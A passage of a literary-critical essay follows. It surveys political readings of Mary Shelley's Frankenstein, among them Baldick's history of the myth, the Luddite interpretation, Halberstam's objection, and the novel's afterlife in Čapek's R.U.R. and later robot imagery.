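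Baldick suggests in a footnote that Moretti too easily accepted the second-hand view of *Frankenstein* as a conservative fable because he was arguing against critics who believed that literature is radical by nature. This seems right. Moretti quotes the creature's pleas but concludes that man is good and the monster evil. That is Victor's opinion, which the creature spends several chapters disputing.

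More generally, Baldick objects that the comparison between the stitched-up body and the new industrial workforce, though "perceptive", relies "slightly prematurely" on the later myth. By 1866 *Punch* could draw the monster as a gigantic labourer and expect everyone to understand, but there is no sign that readers in 1818 saw him that way.

Moretti could have found some support in the German poet Friedrich Schiller, whom Baldick himself discusses. In 1795 Schiller described modern society as a mechanism pieced together from lifeless parts, and blamed the division of labour for reducing each person to a fragment. So a writer of Mary Shelley's time could imagine society as a badly assembled body without having seen a factory town. However, Moretti needs the image to apply to one class, and Schiller applied it to everyone.

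### The case for the Luddites

The Luddites were at least active around the time Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. Framework knitters in the Midlands, wool workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire attacked machines and, later, their employers. Gardner writes that the government sent 12,000 soldiers to stop them, more than Wellington had commanded in Portugal in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron, who had spoken against the bill in the House of Lords, was Shelley's neighbour near Geneva when she began the novel in 1816.

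Gardner develops O'Flinn's suggestion in detail, with Victor as the government and the upper classes. The Luddites petitioned Parliament, which ignored them. They sent warning letters and destroyed property, then turned to murder after the mill owner William Cartwright shot two of them during an attack in April 1812. She argues that the creature likewise pleads and threatens before he acts, and that he kills nobody until a man shoots him just after he has saved a girl from drowning.

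The shooting is a good parallel, but the rest of the sequence doesn't fit. By the time the creature first pleads with Victor, he has already burned the cottage, killed William and framed Justine. He also chooses his victims differently. The Luddites broke only the frames of employers who had cut wages, according to a newspaper report Gardner quotes, while the creature kills a child, a friend and a bride who have done him no harm, to hurt Victor.

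The Luddites are also the wrong kind of worker for O'Flinn's theory, because the bourgeoisie had not created them. Many were skilled men from old trades, fighting because machines and cheap labour were destroying those trades. Gardner partly acknowledges this difference from the creature, who never had a place in society, when she says that the textile workers had once held the place they were demanding.

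Her most useful evidence is *The Beggar's Complaint*, an 1813 pamphlet in which George Beaumont defended the Luddites. He calls the aristocracy a "proud monster" and tells it that the misery of the poor is "thy legitimate offspring". Wollstonecraft had written something very similar about the old regime in France, and the pamphlet shows that people were still using the monster imagery of the 1790s to argue about English weavers five years before *Frankenstein* came out, though Mary Shelley may not have known it.

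Gardner admits that there is no "hard and fast evidence" that Mary Shelley meant the novel to be read this way, but she cites a letter Mary wrote to Percy about the radical journalist William Cobbett, who Mary thought was making the multitude want revenge. "I actually shudder to read it", Mary wrote, and she predicted that a revolution in which he had any power would not be bloodless. Gardner dates the letter 30 September 1816, from Marlow. The year must be 1817, because the Shelleys did not move to Marlow until that spring, and Cobbett's cheap edition, which Gardner says provoked the letter, did not start until November 1816.

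The letter shows how Mary Shelley felt about popular revolt a few months before the book appeared, and her feelings were closer to Burke's than O'Flinn's reading suggests. It isn't evidence of what she had in mind when she planned the novel, because by September 1817 she had already finished it and found a publisher.

Gardner's conclusion is milder than O'Flinn's. She thinks the novel is a case for kindness from the rich that would leave the class system in place. On that reading, it resembles *Mary Barton*. O'Flinn thinks the whole process leads to the revolt.

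Baldick objected that O'Flinn had preferred the Luddites to the French Revolution, an earlier and "more lastingly traumatic" shock. The novel supports his objection. Mary Shelley sent Victor to the university where Barruel claimed the conspiracy began and had the creature learn history from a French revolutionary, but she put no looms or stocking-frames in the book. The Luddites may have made the old imagery feel urgent again in 1816, but they aren't needed to explain where it came from.

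### Halberstam's objection

In *Skin Shows* (1995), a book on Gothic monsters, Halberstam raised a different objection. Halberstam liked Moretti's description of the creature as a "totalizing" monster, one who threatens the whole world. But Moretti then gave the monster one main meaning, and Halberstam thinks an interpretation like that always leaves out some part of the monster. Someone who reads the novel only as a story about childbirth, or only as one about class, will miss its other meanings.

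Moretti complained that the phrase "race of devils" turns a class into something natural. Halberstam replies that Moretti has assumed race is natural, when people construct it just as they construct class. Victor's first description of the living creature mentions his yellow skin, and later uses of the monster also support Halberstam, since Canning used him to represent West Indian slaves and Tenniel used him to represent the Irish, not factory workers.

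Halberstam also rejects Moretti's assumption that class and family are separate subjects in the novel, which Moretti made when he said that Mary Shelley put the family before production. In Halberstam's reading, the struggle between owner and worker takes place inside the family, between a father and the son he rejects. This partly answers the complaint that the book has no factories, because the creature can be at the mercy of someone with power over him without having an employer.

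The criticism is slightly unfair to Moretti, who said that economics could not wholly explain the fear these monsters arouse and who devoted the later part of his essay to sex and the unconscious. Halberstam also overcorrects by claiming that "no reading is false". If that were true, Halberstam would have no grounds for correcting Moretti's assumption about race.

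## Baldick's history of the myth, 1987, and the creation that turns on its makers

Baldick tried to explain why the monster has so many meanings, eight years before Halberstam objected to critics who give it one main meaning. His book *In Frankenstein's Shadow* (1987) covers the period from the fall of the Bastille to the First World War. Only about eighty of its 207 pages deal directly with Mary Shelley's novel, and much of the book is about what other people did with her story.

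### A plot in two sentences

Baldick says the plot fits into two sentences, in which Frankenstein "makes a living creature out of bits of corpses" and the creature then "turns against him and runs amok". People have known this basic story since soon after 1818, often without reading the book. Baldick calls it a myth to distinguish it from the text of the novel. In a passage that Marilyn Butler quoted in the London Review of Books, he says he is studying the "process of adaptation, allusion and revision" that keeps such a myth alive. On this view, Peake and Canning added to the myth's meaning, however badly they misread the novel.

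Baldick showed how common the image of a monstrous birth was in the 1790s. Butler thought this turned the fable into "a collaborative popular invention". Other critics had explained the plot by Mary Shelley's dead babies, her father or her husband, as if she alone had thought of the image. After Baldick's work, Butler found their guesswork short-sighted.

Baldick's two-sentence summary of the myth leaves out Victor's desertion of the creature. Without it, the creature has no reason to turn on his maker, and the story fits Burke's view better than the radical one. A radical version has to restore the desertion, as Gaskell did when she wrote that "we" become the people's enemies. Baldick's summary is probably accurate about what most people remember, but that version already favours Burke's view.

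Calling the book a myth can also diminish it. Myths have no known author or date, so people take their lessons as timeless truths and may forget that a particular woman wrote this one during a political quarrel. Those who know the story only from comics and films have usually met a creature who cannot argue. Baldick was aware of this danger, and in his chapter on the novel he tries to keep the later versions out of his reading, an effort he calls a quarantine.

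Baldick thinks the novel lends itself to so many uses because Mary Shelley overloaded it. Its psychological, educational, sexual, Miltonic and political meanings "overlap and interfere with one another", so no single line of interpretation can exclude the others. The wedding night, for example, contains evidence for several readings. Victor, with a pistol hidden in his clothes, dreads a "combat" and sends Elizabeth to bed alone. A Freudian can say that he is afraid of sex, and point to his earlier dream in which he kisses Elizabeth and she turns into his mother's corpse. A reader of *Paradise Lost* will remember that Eve also comes to harm after she and Adam separate. A political reader can answer that the creature is carrying out a threat he made after Victor broke a promise.

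Baldick does not go as far as Halberstam, who claims that no reading is false, because he still argues against readings he thinks too neat. Some Freudians read the creature as Victor's id, the part of the mind that holds forbidden wishes. Baldick replies that the creature is often the more rational of the two and, by constantly reminding Victor of his duties, behaves more like a conscience.

### Two readings that come too early

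Baldick starts by setting aside two popular readings of the novel, as a prophecy about technology and as a warning against human presumption. He calls them "premature" rather than wrong, because both became part of the myth later.

Victor has no labour-saving purpose, as Baldick also noted against Moretti, and the creature has nothing mechanical about him. He is fully human, perhaps more so than his maker, and Baldick thinks that reading him as a machine, even allegorically, misses what is most disturbing about him. Jones (2006), in *Frankenstein and the Monster of Technology*, adds that Mary Shelley showed little interest in machines even when her subject gave her reason to include them. She set *The Last Man* (1826) in the twenty-first century, and its most futuristic device is the passenger balloon. Jones compares the novel with a comic sketch of 1829 in which steam-powered servants open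 doors for aristocrats, and argues that Shelley could have used such imagery if she had wanted to. The sketch came out too late to have influenced either novel, though it shows that such a joke was possible at the time.

Baldick argues against reading the novel as a story of presumption, because Victor has nobody to offend. Faust has a devil to tempt him and Prometheus has Jove to punish him, but Victor has neither. He first hopes to banish disease, and in the end he makes one living being. If that is blasphemy, Baldick says, then all parents are guilty of it. God hardly appears in the novel except in exclamations and as a character in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which the creature reads. When the creature swears a solemn oath to Victor, he swears "by you that made me". Baldick accepts that the novel expresses doubts about the rewards of knowledge, but he thinks the harm comes from seeking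 it in isolation.

### Victor's secret work

If Victor has broken no divine law, his offence must be against other people, and Baldick finds it in the way Victor works. Victor hides from his family, his friend and his fiancée, and speaks of his "secret toil". Baldick calls the creature "the spirit of private production brought to life", meaning work done for one's own ends, cut off from society and answerable to nobody. He reads the creature's unexplained ugliness as a visible sign of the conditions in which Victor made him.

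Baldick also connects Victor with the middle class, which liked to credit its rise to self-denial. Victor puts off his marriage for his work and creates a creature who has no company at all. He neglects the living to animate the dead, and the creature then kills his friend and his bride. In Baldick's account, the great difference between them is that only Victor chose to be alone.

This reading suits the novel better than Moretti's because it does not require a factory or an employer, and it gives the secrecy and the ugliness a common cause. Its weak point is the word "production", since Victor has nothing to sell and his habits are closer to those of an obsessive inventor or a novelist than to those of a manufacturer. The link with self-denial is also a little premature by Baldick's own standard, because the economist Nassau Senior did not give the theory that profit rewards abstinence its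 classic form until 1836. David McNally put the point more modestly in a 2011 passage that Red Wedge quotes, where he says the novel condemns "individualistic enterprise detached from social obligations".

### Melville, Dickens and Butler's doubts

In the second half of his book, Baldick looks for the same pattern in later fiction. In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), Captain Ahab sacrifices his ship to his hatred of the white whale that took his leg. According to Butler's summary, Baldick treats Ahab, rather than the whale, as the monster, and sees the energy of American expansion in what drives him. The whale is mute, and the narrator, Ishmael, has to speak for it. In Charles Dickens, Baldick finds monsters who "are our own creatures", products of the society that fears them. One of his examples is *Great Expectations* (1861), in which a convict secretly pays to turn a blacksmith's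 boy, Pip, into a gentleman. When Pip learns who made him a gentleman, he compares himself with the student pursued by the creature he had made, except that Pip is pursued by the creature who made him. This comparison openly alludes to *Frankenstein*, while the case for *Moby-Dick* depends more on the similarity between the plots.

Butler praised Baldick's book, saying that nobody else had matched the story's prehistory so well with its later career, and that he challenged or enriched every study of the Romantic or Gothic novel in English. But she thought the criticism was bound to get worse in the second half, where he has to treat many good novels "as the sum of their plots" and measure them against one flawed book. Her complaint applies to his basic method, because if two sentences are enough to define the myth, many stories about ungrateful children or runaway schemes will qualify.

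Christie, in *The Critical Metamorphoses of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*, found Baldick's account of the language of monsters "utterly convincing" but complained that it "skirts the issue of whose side Mary Shelley is on". Baldick does answer that question, by agreeing with O'Flinn that Shelley was an anxious liberal. But that answer will not satisfy anyone who suspects, as Christie does, that the novel is more conservative than many academic critics want to admit.

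According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Menrva Books, Baldick concluded that the myth's strongest associations are with human relationships, the family, work and politics. The list does not include technology, which most people by 1987 thought was the story's subject.

### From rebellious workers to rebellious machines

The Victorian monster represented a person or a crowd. Jones points out that Gaskell compares the creature to mill workers and never to the machinery they tended. He finds the beginnings of the modern fear of machines in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire by the novelist Samuel Butler about a country that has destroyed its machines. One of its philosophers had described the threat from machines in terms of a household afraid of its staff, warning that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Jones says that *Erewhon* descends from *Frankenstein*,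 but evolution is the more obvious source, since Butler first tried out the idea in an 1863 newspaper article called "Darwin among the Machines".

The two lines met in *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in January 1921 and introduced the word "robot". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, Čapek first wanted a word meaning "workers", until his brother Josef suggested "robot". It comes from the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords, and serfdom in Bohemia had ended only in 1848.

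Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, reconstructs what early audiences saw in Čapek's play. The Robots are made of organic matter, not metal. They replace human workers in factories and armies worldwide, and a scientist at the firm gives them a sense of pain so they will stop damaging themselves. They form an international organization, seize the factory and kill everyone except the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The managers had planned to divide them by building "National Robots" who would hate Robots made in other countries.

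Much of this resembles *Frankenstein* and Victorian uses of the story. The factory's manager says that Robots "have no soul", as Gaskell said of her monster. Radius, the rebel leader, has worked in the factory library, and justifies the massacre from his reading: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings". Mary Shelley's creature also learned about mankind from a history book, though it made him weep. The heroine of *R.U.R.* burns the formula for making Robots, much as Victor tears apart the creature's mate. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* calls the debt to Mary Shelley "substantial". The likenesses are strong, but they don't prove that Čapek worked from her novel, because Prague had its own legend of an artificial servant that runs wild, the golem.

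When the play reached New York in October 1922, the *New York Times* headlined its review "A Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein". Five days later the same critic, John Corbin, wrote that the play evoked Russia's experiment, and that civilization's true enemy was "not the machine, but the mechanized human being". Writers in the labour press often took the other side, in a quarrel much like that of the 1790s. Rosa Knuuti of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, wrote that the "people" whom the Robots kill should be understood as the ruling class.

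Over the next ten years people came to picture the robot as a machine, a change Higbie follows through costumes and cartoons. In the 1922 New York production the Robots wore grey tops and black trousers, and the poster showed clenched fists. By 1929 they had riveted helmets. That January a British showman arrived in New York with a metal man with "R.U.R." written across its chest. In 1931 the American musicians' union ran advertisements against the "Robot" that was replacing live players in cinemas with recorded sound. The *New York Times* noted in 1933 that the word "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines, and now meant "machines raised almost to the level of humanity".

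Between 1922 and 1931, the robot changed from a worker who threatened his employers into a machine that threatened workers. Higbie attributes this change mainly to the fear of unemployment. The dates support him, since American unions were already worrying about automation in the late 1920s, before the Depression. Higbie also thinks that fewer people by then imagined workers as a danger to civilization, partly because labour writers had fought that image and partly because business had so much power over how people pictured industrial life. This second explanation is plausible but harder to test.

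Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) shows the separation taking place. An inventor builds a robot double of Maria, the workers' spiritual leader, and it incites them to smash the machines, which floods their own city. When they realize what has happened, they burn the robot. The workers and the artificial being are now separate characters, and the robot misleads the workers. An American reviewer noticed both *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* in the film. Four years later, James Whale gave Victor a laboratory full of electrical equipment and put bolts in the creature's neck. Jones calls the bolts a small but vivid sign that the creature was becoming a technological object.

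The change left a confusion that Jones describes well. If *Frankenstein* is a protest against technology, the creature has to be both the dangerous machine and the rebel who attacks it. Jones, playing devil's advocate, says that the only machine-breaker in the novel is Victor, when he destroys the half-made female. The creature wants another experiment, and he makes the threat that opponents of technology like to quote, "You are my creator, but I am your master", because Victor has just refused to go on with the work.

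Denson (2025) argues in *Bride of Frankenstein*, a study of Whale's 1935 sequel, that new media keep changing what the old films mean, and that the sequel will remind today's viewers of generative AI, although it is clearly not about artificial intelligence. This is close to Baldick's idea that later users make the myth's meaning, but Denson's subject is media rather than class.

### Politicians, playwrights and critics

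The claim that nineteenth-century political use of the myth shaped the popular story is easily confused with the claim that the critics of the 1980s shaped it.

Good evidence supports part of the first claim. Canning, Gaskell and *Punch* all used the monster to represent people who frightened their rulers. Christie says that political readings dominated nineteenth-century usage, and quotes the biographer William St Clair, who called "to create a Frankenstein monster" a political cliché of the period. Politicians and cartoonists taught the public to apply the story to anything that people had made and could no longer control. They had less influence on the plot, since the silent creature and the laboratory came from the theatre. There is also no evidence that Čapek, Lang or Whale had *Punch* or *Mary Barton* in mind. The best evidence of a link is Corbin's pair of articles, which show that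 in 1922 a newspaper could still connect the name Frankenstein with a workers' revolution.

Most of the second claim cannot be true, because the stage plays, *R.U.R.* and Whale's film all came decades before Moretti's essay. Even the theoretical version of the machine reading was older than the essay. The political theorist Langdon Winner ended his book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) with a chapter called "Frankenstein's Problem".

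Moretti, O'Flinn and Baldick did change how later critics read the story. Christie discusses O'Flinn and Baldick as part of the standard scholarship, and Jones borrows Baldick's account of Gaskell. There is less evidence that they influenced readers outside universities. According to a review in Overland, Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine*, a recent history of the Luddites, treats *Frankenstein* as a political allegory influenced by their rising. O'Flinn made a similar argument, but that does not show that Merchant got the idea from him. Nearly twenty years after Baldick called the technological reading premature, Jones reported that almost all his university students still came to class believing that the novel was against technology.
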